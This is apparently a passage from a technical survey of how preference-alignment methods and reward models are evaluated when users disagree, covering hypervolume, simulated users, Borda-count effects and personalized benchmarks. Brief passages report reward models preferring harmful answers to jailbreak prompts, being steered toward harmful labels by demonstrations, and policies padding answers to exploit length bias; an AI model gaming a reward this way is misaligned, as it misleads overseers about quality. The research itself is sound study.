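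Mao and colleagues attribute the benefit to coverage. A policy does worse in directions far from those it was trained on, so responses written for nearby, more familiar directions can be better even for the target user. They prove that the neighbourhood method does better on average if this is true and if a response's score changes little between neighbouring directions. Geometry alone doesn't guarantee that the change is small. A response's scores in two directions an angle $\alpha$ apart can differ by up to $2R\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $R$ is the greatest length of a reward vector. With two scores of up to 100, $R$ is about 141, and at 30° the limit is 73 points, more than the gap between S and L for either user. The scores they measured agreed much better than this worst case, at least over small angles. When they rotated directions by 10°, the old and new scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.96.

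Coverage can't be the whole explanation, however. Every direction within 30° of a 45° target is at least 15°, so none of DPA's neighbours were inside its training range, although some were closer to it than the target was. The instruction-tuned policy had the highest win rate despite having no training on directions. Variety may also matter, because five different instructions probably produce more varied responses than one instruction repeated five times, and picking the best of five works better when the candidates vary. A baseline sampled at a higher temperature would help separate the two explanations.

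This kind of evaluation applies the preference direction literally. In one example at 45°, where verbosity counts as much as helpfulness, a user asked for synonyms for "beautiful". The baseline answer gave ten and a short explanation, while the neighbourhood answer gave 50 and won. That result is correct for a user with these weights, but the experiment doesn't show whether such a user exists.

### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

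When a policy can make several trade-offs, researchers often report the whole range of results instead of a score for each user. One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of results that no other result dominates. To compare DPA with other methods, Wang and colleagues plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity for each direction and checked which method's curve lay further out.

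To draw a front, the evaluator has to decide whether higher or lower values of each objective are better. If less verbosity is better, brevity can be defined as 100 minus verbosity. S is then (60, 80) and L is (70, 20), so neither dominates the other and both are on the front. If more verbosity is better, L dominates S and only L is on the front. The two users disagree about whether more or less verbosity is better, so no single front represents what both want.

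*Hypervolume* reduces a front to one number. It is the area that the front dominates (or the volume, with three or more objectives), measured from a reference point that is worse than every result. If higher brevity is better and the reference point is (0, 0), S covers a rectangle of 60 × 80 = 4,800 and L adds a strip of 10 × 20 = 200, for a total of 5,000. A policy that gives everyone a medium answer, M, with a helpfulness of 68 and a brevity of 65, has a hypervolume of 68 × 65 = 4,420, so the policy that writes both S and L looks better. But if the evaluator moves the reference point to (50, 0), because no serious answer has a helpfulness below 50, the ranking reverses, with S and L together covering 1,000 and M covering 1,170.

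The front and the hypervolume also don't depend on which user gets which answer. A policy that swaps the two users' answers still produces S and L, so it has the same front and hypervolume (5,000) as the policy that gets both users right. The preference-weighted inner product, which is the mean over users in the table above, is 34 for the swapped policy, 70 for the correct one and 54.4 for M. An evaluator who wants to know whether a policy follows directions should therefore report this mean alongside any front.

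Averaging the preference-weighted inner product over users also hides how much their scores differ. A mean of 70 could come from two users with 70 each or, as here, from one with 104 and one with 36. The inner product also assumes that every user trades one attribute for another at a constant rate. For the host, one point less verbosity is always worth 0.75 points of helpfulness. Suppose a policy can write S, L or a third answer, N, with a helpfulness of 63 and a brevity of 50. Neither S nor L dominates N, so all three are on the front. Yet writing S 70% of the time and L 30% of the time averages (63, 62), which matches N on helpfulness and beats it on brevity. S or L must therefore score higher than N for any user who puts positive weight on both attributes. A user who needs a helpfulness of at least 62 and a brevity of at least 40 would still choose N, because S and L each fail one requirement.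 Wang and colleagues reasonably defend linear weights on the grounds that varying them reaches a significant part of the front, but that part excludes answers like N.

Averaging over prompts can also hide differences. A policy that writes S for half its prompts and L for the other half has the same average scores as one whose responses all score halfway between S and L, though users would probably notice the difference.

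### When the scorer defines the preferences

In the wine-stain example, errors could come from the reward vector's scores for the answers or from the direction used to represent the user's preferences. Some researchers avoid both errors by using a scoring function to define the preferences. They generate preference labels with the function, use them to train or prompt a policy, and grade the policy's responses with the same function. Poor results can't then be due to an inaccurate scorer, so the evaluation can show whether a method is able to learn several known preferences at once. This is difficult to establish with people because their preferences are never fully known.

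Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, used this approach to test a version of DPO with several component policies, or experts. Each expert $k$ has its own reward $r_k$ and a mixture weight $w_k$, and the probability of a label is a weighted average of the experts' Bradley-Terry probabilities:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

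During training, the algorithm estimates how responsible each expert is for each label. If two experts have equal weights and assign probabilities of 90% and 30% to the preferred response, their responsibilities are 75% and 25%. The first expert then learns more from that pair, so over time each expert should specialise in the preferences it already fits best.

In their main experiment, Bohne and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews from prompts in the IMDb dataset. They used three reward functions, one each for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar, to label the training pairs and then to score reviews from 10,000 test prompts. This version of their method, called Mix-DPO, used three output layers ("heads") on one shared network as its experts.

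| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, all heads combined | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Head 0 alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |

The combined policy scores higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment and grammar but lower on informativeness. It has the higher inner product when all three are weighted equally, but a reader who gave informativeness about twice the weight of each of the other two would be better off with ordinary DPO. The combined policy is also less informative than any of its three heads alone. Using a single head for each reader might therefore work better than combining them, but the evaluator would have to know which head suits each reader.

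The evidence that the heads specialised is weak. The average responsibilities started at one third each and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Fixing the mixture weights at one third gave scores of 0.646, 0.318 and 0.239, almost the same as learning them did. The comparison with a version that used three separate networks is inconclusive, because the paper gives that version's grammar score as 0.465 in one table and 0.232 in another.

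In a second experiment, Bohne and colleagues added book reviews and let the mixture weights depend on the prompt, a version they call MoE-DPO. With these learned weights, the sentiment score was 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 under ordinary DPO. The two groups stand for different users, but the scorer rewards positive sentiment in both, so their preferences don't conflict. The three objectives in the first experiment can compete, but most readers would welcome improvement on each of them. Neither experiment includes a pair of users like the host and the owner of the week-old stain, who want opposite changes to the same answer.

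### Simulated users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, came closer to simulating disagreement between people. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight answers to each from leading language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They chose strong models so that the answers would differ in style and content more than in quality. Ten published reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user $i$ is a set of ten weights, and the user's opinion of an answer is the weighted sum of the scores:

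$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b\, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

This is the same inner product, with reward models in place of attributes. The weights are positive, add up to one and come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly they are spread. When $\alpha$ is very small, almost every user has nearly the same preferences as one of the ten reward models. When it is large, all users have similar weights and therefore similar preferences. Zollo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for their main experiments.

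The resulting users often disagree. In a population of 1,000, a single answer won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. For comparison, Zollo and colleagues gave one reward model 1,000 written descriptions of people and had it score the answers for each. One answer then won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts with the weighted reward models, compared with 30% with the descriptions.

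Zollo and colleagues also compared the simulated users with people, since disagreement among simulated users doesn't make them realistic. They used OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from a large and varied sample of Americans. For each question, they measured the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers and subtracted it from one. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. However, ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored nearly as high. Against people earning less than $30,000, it scored 0.833 and the simulated users scored 0.838. The comparison also treats each question separately, so a simulated population can match the human answers to every question even if its members combine opinions in ways that no real person does.

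A higher score from a simulated user does not prove that the policy has learned that user's tastes. In their personalisation experiments, Zollo and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B, a small open model, up to five examples of answers that a simulated user had liked or disliked, then had it answer a new prompt for that user. Examples of liked answers worked best, but the user's score also rose when the examples were disliked answers labelled as liked. Zollo and colleagues offer a probable reason: all the examples came from stronger models and so taught the small model to write better answers in general. To test for personalisation, an evaluator could also score each answer with other users' weights and check whether the intended user benefits most.

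Zollo and colleagues present the benchmark as a testing ground for methods and don't claim that their users are faithful models of people. The formula limits the range of tastes. Because no weight is negative, every simulated user prefers answer A to answer B whenever all ten reward models score A higher. If all ten scored L above S, no simulated user would choose S, however many the evaluator drew, so the population could not include the dinner host. Each reward model was also trained on labels pooled across many raters or data sources, so the differences between the models may come more from their training data and base models than from differences between individual people.

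## How well reward models judge when people disagree

When a developer pools labels from people who disagree, training still produces one score for each response. If the training data includes every vote, the ideal gap between two responses' scores is small, about 0.4 for a 60/40 split and zero for an even one. If the data includes only the majority's choice, a 60/40 split looks unanimous and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the model can end up predicting near-unanimous agreement.

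### Pooled votes and the Borda count

A reward model can't fit each pair separately, because a response has the same score in every comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking results when the votes depend on *hidden context*. This is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they were applying. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by a voting rule, the *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative:

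$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of votes for $a$ over $b$. The theorem requires a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give each response any score, and a penalty on squared scores. Under these conditions, the fitted scores $\hat u$ satisfy

$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big) + c\,\hat u(a) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

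where $c$ is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. The right side is proportional to the Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This can contradict the majority. Suppose the wine-stain dataset also contains a vague answer, V, which only suggests a dry cleaner. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers L, S, V. The other 40% rank them S, V, L because they dislike long answers.

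| Response | Preferred to S | Preferred to L | Preferred to V | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| L | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| V | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

S gets the highest score although 60% of raters prefer L to S. With a negligible penalty, the fitted gap is about 0.3 in favour of S, which implies that 58% of raters would choose S over L, although only 40% do. Removing V from the dataset would put L on top, even though nobody ranks V first. L's supporters could also put L on top by claiming to prefer V to S, which would cut S's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

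Votes also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a college-admissions chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users vote against it four to one, so the reward model scores an answer that mentions it 1.4 points below one that doesn't. This loss of information differs from the one in the wine-stain example, where averaging the two users' directions lost which user got which answer.

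The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility in some cases, such as when the hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. Tired or careless raters might roughly satisfy this condition, but a group that consistently dislikes long answers doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, because even an unlimited number of comparisons doesn't always contain enough information.

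They tested a partial remedy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully, the helpful-only reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the harmless-only model and 25.1% for the mixed model. Tanwar and Atanasova's small mixed models, by contrast, were about as easy to fool as helpful-only ones.

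Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to return a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, so disagreement can appear as a wide distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues graded responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions, so that a response had to look acceptable on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With this grading, one version of the model preferred the harmful response on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 32.1% without it. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons with this grading was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on mixed data.

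### When the prompt contains the preference

Most benchmarks for reward models assume that one response is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best response depends on the prompt. It has 1,097 requests, selected from 3,371 candidates in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each request has four answers, which language models wrote in styles that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For every answer, a language model then wrote a version of the request that called for that style, plus two paraphrases. For example, one request asked for a definition of armed robbery. A version asking for a precise legal definition matched a terse, formal answer, and another about a safety workshop for teenagers matched a casual, wordy one.

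Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the matching answer beats one of the other three, and best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which it beats all three. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a request produce the same ranking of the four answers. The last row of the table gives calculated results for a hypothetical scorer that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order.

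| Scorer | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers together | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer alone | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer alone | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
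| Scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The best scorers did use the stated preferences, but they picked the wrong answer about half the time when choosing among four. Size wasn't decisive, since Qwen3-235B, a general language model acting as a judge, was only about as accurate as an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and its rankings changed far more often when the request was rephrased. High consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, as the last row shows. A policy trained with DPO and used as a reward model had only 55.38% pairwise accuracy, compared with 62.68% for an ordinary reward model from the same family (Tulu 3).

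Ties may explain some of the low scores. One small language model that rated each answer separately got 43.77% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error, and a model that gives round-number ratings will probably produce many ties.

A reward model can't raise its total on the benchmark by always favoring the same kind of answer. If it always scores the longest of the four answers highest, it will be right on the one prompt that calls for that answer and wrong on the other three. However, language models wrote all the requests and answers, and Zhou and Li say they don't know whether text written by people would produce the same rankings. Real users also often leave their preferences out of the prompt.

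### When the prompt leaves the preference out

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The source dataset includes a short rubric for each question, listing what the user wants the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's needs, giving those that followed the rubric about 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoided it about 1.5.

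The reward models received the question and the answers, but not the rubric or the user's history. None exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three domains. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. With the rubrics, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The pairs were therefore easy to judge when the user's preferences were given, so accuracy without the rubrics mostly measures how well a model can infer those preferences from the question.

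It's more surprising that the models beat chance at all. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal requirements overlap with what most people would want. In their case study's question about a problem at work, for example, nearly anyone would benefit from advice on talking to the supervisor. Annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on general helpfulness, so a reward model could often find the right answer without information about the user's tastes.

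Style may have helped a little too. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" identified the chosen answer 61–65% of the time after training on part of the benchmark. Ma and colleagues treat this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, and they found that paraphrasing all the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points. But the best dedicated reward model scored only 67.8% on arts questions, so a style signal that gives up to 65% accuracy isn't negligible, even though the reward models couldn't have learned it from the benchmark itself.

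Giving a reward model more information about the user doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues added users' past questions to the input, accuracy fell, probably because ordinary reward models never see such material in training. They then had a separate model read the history and guess the user's rubric, and gave that guess to the reward model. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the results without any user information.

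### What the score's inputs contain

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show why a reward model scores one answer above another. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example about mitochondria in which a short, correct answer scores 1.23 and a longer, incorrect one scores −0.92. The model may have scored the second answer lower because it is wrong or because it is longer, and the scores alone don't show which.

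Their benchmark, MRMBench, instead examines the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers that a final layer normally turns into a score. Huo and colleagues left the rest of the reward model fixed and trained a new final layer, or *probe*, to predict human labels for the answer. The six sets of labels cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the probe predicts verbosity well on new examples, the internal state must contain information about verbosity.

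No reward model ranked near the top on all six. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the best average, scored 79.6% when each quality had two labels and 67.0% when it had three. A smaller model, RM-Gemma-2B, was slightly better at recognising correct answers (74.5% against 72.6%) but far worse at recognising harmless ones (54.5% against 90.9%).

Some of these percentages probably overstate how well the models do. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity with two labels, most likely because about 91% of the test answers have the same label and the probes learned to predict it every time. Comparing the scores with the accuracy of that constant guess would show how much the probes had found.

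Probes also can't show whether a quality raises or lowers the score. Two reward models could both encode verbosity perfectly, even if one rewards long answers and the other penalises them. They would get the same result on MRMBench but lead the dinner host to opposite choices. An evaluator who has to satisfy conflicting preferences would therefore need to check the actual scores, for example on pairs of answers that differ only in length.

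### Steering a reward model with examples

An evaluator could adapt a reward model to a group of users by showing it some of their choices, instead of retraining it for each group. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model to work this way. Its input is several demonstrations, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, followed by the response to be scored. The score depends on the demonstrations, while the model's weights stay fixed.

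The model returns two numbers for each response, a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. The utilities work like ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, so the predicted chance that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l)$. The confidences determine how certain that prediction is. Together, the utilities and confidences define a Beta distribution over the possible values of this chance. Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice but penalises it for moving far from a flat distribution, in which every value is equally plausible. The penalty weakens as the number of demonstrations grows.

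When a pair has a single recorded choice, the ordinary loss pushes the gap between the two responses' scores up without limit. Hong and colleagues proved that their loss has a finite optimum. With their preferred setting, the ideal prediction for such a pair is about 92% after one demonstration and 99% after eight.

They also tested whether the model could follow a mixture of preferences. They took demonstrations from a safety dataset and reversed the labels on a fraction of them, from none to all in steps of 10%. They then measured how often the model chose the reversed answer on new pairs about moral dilemmas. If it followed the mixture exactly, reversing 30% of the demonstrations would make it choose the reversed answer on 30% of the pairs. The average gap between the two fractions was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64, and it was smaller than for a language model judge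 of the same size at every number of demonstrations tested. A scorer that always followed the majority of the demonstrations would have an average gap of 0.18, and one that chose at random would have a gap of 0.27.

Much of this seems to come from the penalty. On another dataset, with 32 demonstrations, a version that used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss was off by 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the full method.

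A scorer can match the proportions of a mix of preferences without representing the people who hold them. Suppose 30% of users want brevity on cooking questions and agree with everyone else about medicine. A scorer could choose the minority's answer on 30% of all pairs but choose it on the wrong ones. The test measures only the overall rate, and each pair gets only one winner. An evaluator who knows which user made which choice would do better to score each answer several times, using one user's demonstrations at a time.

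With 64 demonstrations, the steered model was about as accurate a general judge as a fixed Bradley-Terry model that used none. On RM-Bench, where each pair has a single correct answer, the steered model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, while the fixed model scored 70.2%. When every demonstration favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, the steered model agreed with the reversed labels up to 89% of the time. Anyone publishing scores from such a model should therefore publish the demonstrations too.

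### Using several reward models

Another solution is to keep several reward models that disagree with each other. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each model $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to one. The set's verdict on a pair is the total weight of the models that prefer the first answer:

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

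A set of weighted reward models is *pairwise calibrated* if, for each pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer L and 40% prefer S, two models are enough, one with a weight of 0.6 that prefers L and another with a weight of 0.4 that prefers S. Selecting the best answer with each model in turn would give both L and S, whereas a single reward model that scores L 0.4 higher than S would select L every time.

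Matching every pair exactly could require a very large set of models, and Halpern and colleagues proved that finding an exact match is computationally intractable in general. An approximate match needs far fewer models, just as a small poll can roughly represent a country. If $k$ models copied the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the true share of annotators who prefer a given response. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so ten models would keep the average squared error to 0.025 or less. The theorem guarantees that such a set exists, but a developer still has to find it without knowing any annotator's full preferences.

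As a practical shortcut, Halpern and colleagues trained one reward model to match the vote shares, then trained each additional model on the errors that remained, adjusting all the weights after each addition. They built sets of up to eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, sets of only two to four models had smaller errors than any single reward model limited to all-or-nothing verdicts could achieve. The improvement tapered off at about six models.

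A baseline that must answer 0 or 1 is easy to beat, because its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair where people split 60/40. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the split itself. A reward gap of 0.4 implies about a 60% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so the error on that pair would be close to zero. To show that a set of reward models predicts vote shares better than a single model, an experiment would need to compare the set's predictions with the probabilities implied by the single model's reward gaps.

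The models in a calibrated set don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Many different populations can produce the same vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover the true one. A calibrated set also doesn't show whether an even split means raters are divided or indifferent, since it returns 50% in both cases. It does give an evaluator several internally consistent points of view, so a policy's results can include its performance under each one as well as an average.

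### Length and family resemblance

A reward model can also be wrong in the same direction on many answers. Length is the most familiar cause. If raters usually chose the more detailed answer, the model can learn to reward length itself, including padding. Suppose it adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, regardless of content. A policy that pads each answer with 60 words would then raise its average score by 0.3 points, and the increase would look exactly like a real improvement.

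Whether favoring longer responses is a bias depends on whose preferences the score should represent. Longer responses suit the user with the week-old stain but not the host, and the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues coded by hand suggest that this kind of conflict is common.

An evaluator can measure how much length affects the score by adding sentences with no useful content to an answer and scoring it again. Comparing policies only on answers of similar length also helps, though it can discard many prompts. Statistically removing everything that correlates with length is riskier. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the correction would remove that benefit too.

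A reward model's score can also depend on which model wrote the text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a general benchmark for reward models, found that reward models tend to favour text from their own base model, the language model they were built from. If an evaluator uses a reward model built from Llama to compare a Llama policy with a Qwen policy, the Llama policy may gain points for familiar phrasing. Unlike the arbitrary offset for each prompt, this advantage depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel when both policies answer the same question. Scoring the answers with reward models built from several model families would show whether the winner changes with the base model.

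The benchmarks differ in how well they guard against reward models' bias toward particular model families. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every Personalized RewardBench pair, so a bias toward Gemini's style wouldn't by itself favour either one. Zhou and Li used answers from seven language models, so a reward model biased toward one of them would lose accuracy whenever the prompt called for another model's answer. Some of the errors in their results may therefore come from this bias rather than from misunderstanding the request.

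### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

Developers consult these benchmarks to find out which reward model will work best in practice. In the Preference Proxy Evaluations study, published in 2024 as *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues ran an early large test of whether accuracy predicts this. They trained policies using different reward models, collected 12,190 human votes on the policies' answers, and checked which measures of the reward models had predicted the votes. Accuracy on pairs that people had judged was among the useful predictors. But the votes came from a general audience, so the study couldn't show whether the same measure would identify the best reward model for users who want different things.

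Later results depend heavily on which reward models the researchers compared. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two base models, using 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and then used each one to train a policy. For every quality they measured, the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. However, the reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data, and more data would tend to improve both accuracy and win rate. The correlation could be much weaker among reward models from different developers.

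Ma and colleagues did compare published models, though only six. They used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a small policy and, separately, to train that policy with PPO. A language model with access to the users' rubrics graded the results. It had agreed with human annotators about which answer was better on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. The table gives averages over the three domains:

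| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| No reward model | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model was also the most useful, but the least accurate, InternLM2 1.8B, came second in both tests. The rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise them to 0.70 and 0.90. Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' strong claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts a reward model's effect on a policy, although it did beat two older personalised benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The narrow confidence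 intervals they report apply to each model's accuracy, not to how well the relationship would hold for other models.

Ma and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero in their PPO runs, so nothing stopped the policy from drifting into text that the reward model overrated. Two of the six policies ended up worse than the one they started from. A reward model that judges ordinary answers well can still be a poor training target under those conditions.

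Pairwise accuracy can also be misleading when reward models are used to compare finished policies. Suppose people prefer policy A's answer to policy B's on 60% of prompts, and a reward model agrees with them on 70% of prompts. If its errors are random, A's measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. This is too low but still correctly puts A ahead, and a few thousand prompts would be enough to make that clear. If every error instead favours B because B writes longer answers, A's measured win rate is only 30%, and the reward model ranks the wrong policy first with the same 70% accuracy.

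## Likelihood-based accuracy and what mixed labels do to it

Likelihood-based accuracy is the share of existing preference pairs in which the policy favors the preferred response. An evaluator calculates it from the probability that the policy gives each response, so the policy doesn't have to generate text first, as it does for scoring with a reward model. Papers define "favors" in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same pair.

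### Ways to rank a pair

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, $\pi(y_w \mid x) > \pi(y_l \mid x)$. Its *length-normalised* form divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens before comparing them. *Implicit-reward accuracy* compares the policy with the reference model. It is the share of pairs that satisfy

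$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} > \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

so a pair counts as correct if training raised the preferred response's log-probability by more, or lowered it by less. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the same quantity under the name "contextual preference accuracy".

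For simpler arithmetic, suppose that the short wine-stain answer, S, has 20 tokens and the long one, L, has 60:

| | S | L | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −95 | S |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −90 | S |
| Policy's log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | L |
| Change from reference model to policy | +2 | +5 | L |

If the label favours L, the policy is wrong by ranking accuracy but right by the other two measures, and if the label favours S, all three results reverse. Such disagreements are common. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the implicit-reward and probability orderings agree about 50% of the time after DPO training, which is no better than chance.

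Reward-model accuracy usually describes a separate model, the scorer. The exception is a DPO-trained policy used as a reward model through its implicit reward. Its reward-model accuracy is then its implicit-reward accuracy, so it can score well on a reward-model benchmark without giving preferred answers the higher probability.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important measure in practice, because a policy's answers are sampled from $\pi$, not from the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They have a similar reservation about length normalisation, since it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. But raw probability penalises long responses, and preferred responses are usually longer. Implicit reward largely avoids this problem because the reference model's log-probabilities also fall with length. But it leaves out any ranking ability the reference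 model already had. Before preference training, every response has an implicit reward of zero, so the policy scores 50% (with half credit for ties) however well its probabilities rank the pairs.

### Advantages and requirements

An evaluator can compute all three measures without choosing a temperature, generating answers or paying a judge. The same model and pairs give the same result every time, apart from small numerical differences. The labels can also come directly from people, which avoids a reward model's errors.

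Likelihood-based accuracy requires the policy's token probabilities for texts it didn't write, which a developer who offers only a chat interface may not provide. Implicit-reward accuracy also requires the reference model. If both responses in a pair are unlike anything the policy would write, ranking them correctly is weak evidence about the quality of its own answers. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, partly because a policy could learn to classify preference pairs well and still write badly.

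### What perfect training does with a split vote

A low ranking accuracy looks like a training failure, but a theorem by Chen and colleagues shows that it can also be the correct solution to the training problem. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the vote shares follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

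$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For DPO, the proof starts from the ideal reward gap, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The implicit-reward gap is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ from the reference model to the policy. Setting the two gaps equal, dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula. For RLHF, the formula follows because the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

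With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60/40 split multiplies the reference model's odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and a 90/10 split multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. An even split leaves the odds, and therefore the reference model's ranking, unchanged.

The reference model in the example favours S by 53 units of log-probability, or odds of about $10^{23}$ to one. A factor of 3.5 billion is far too small to reverse that. At $\beta = 0.1$, L would become the more probable answer only if more than 99.5% of raters preferred it, whereas 63% would be enough at $\beta = 0.01$. The policy in the example has moved 3 units towards L, which is optimal at $\beta = 0.1$ if 57% of raters prefer L. In that case, more training on the true vote shares wouldn't change the policy, even though it gets the pair wrong by ranking accuracy.

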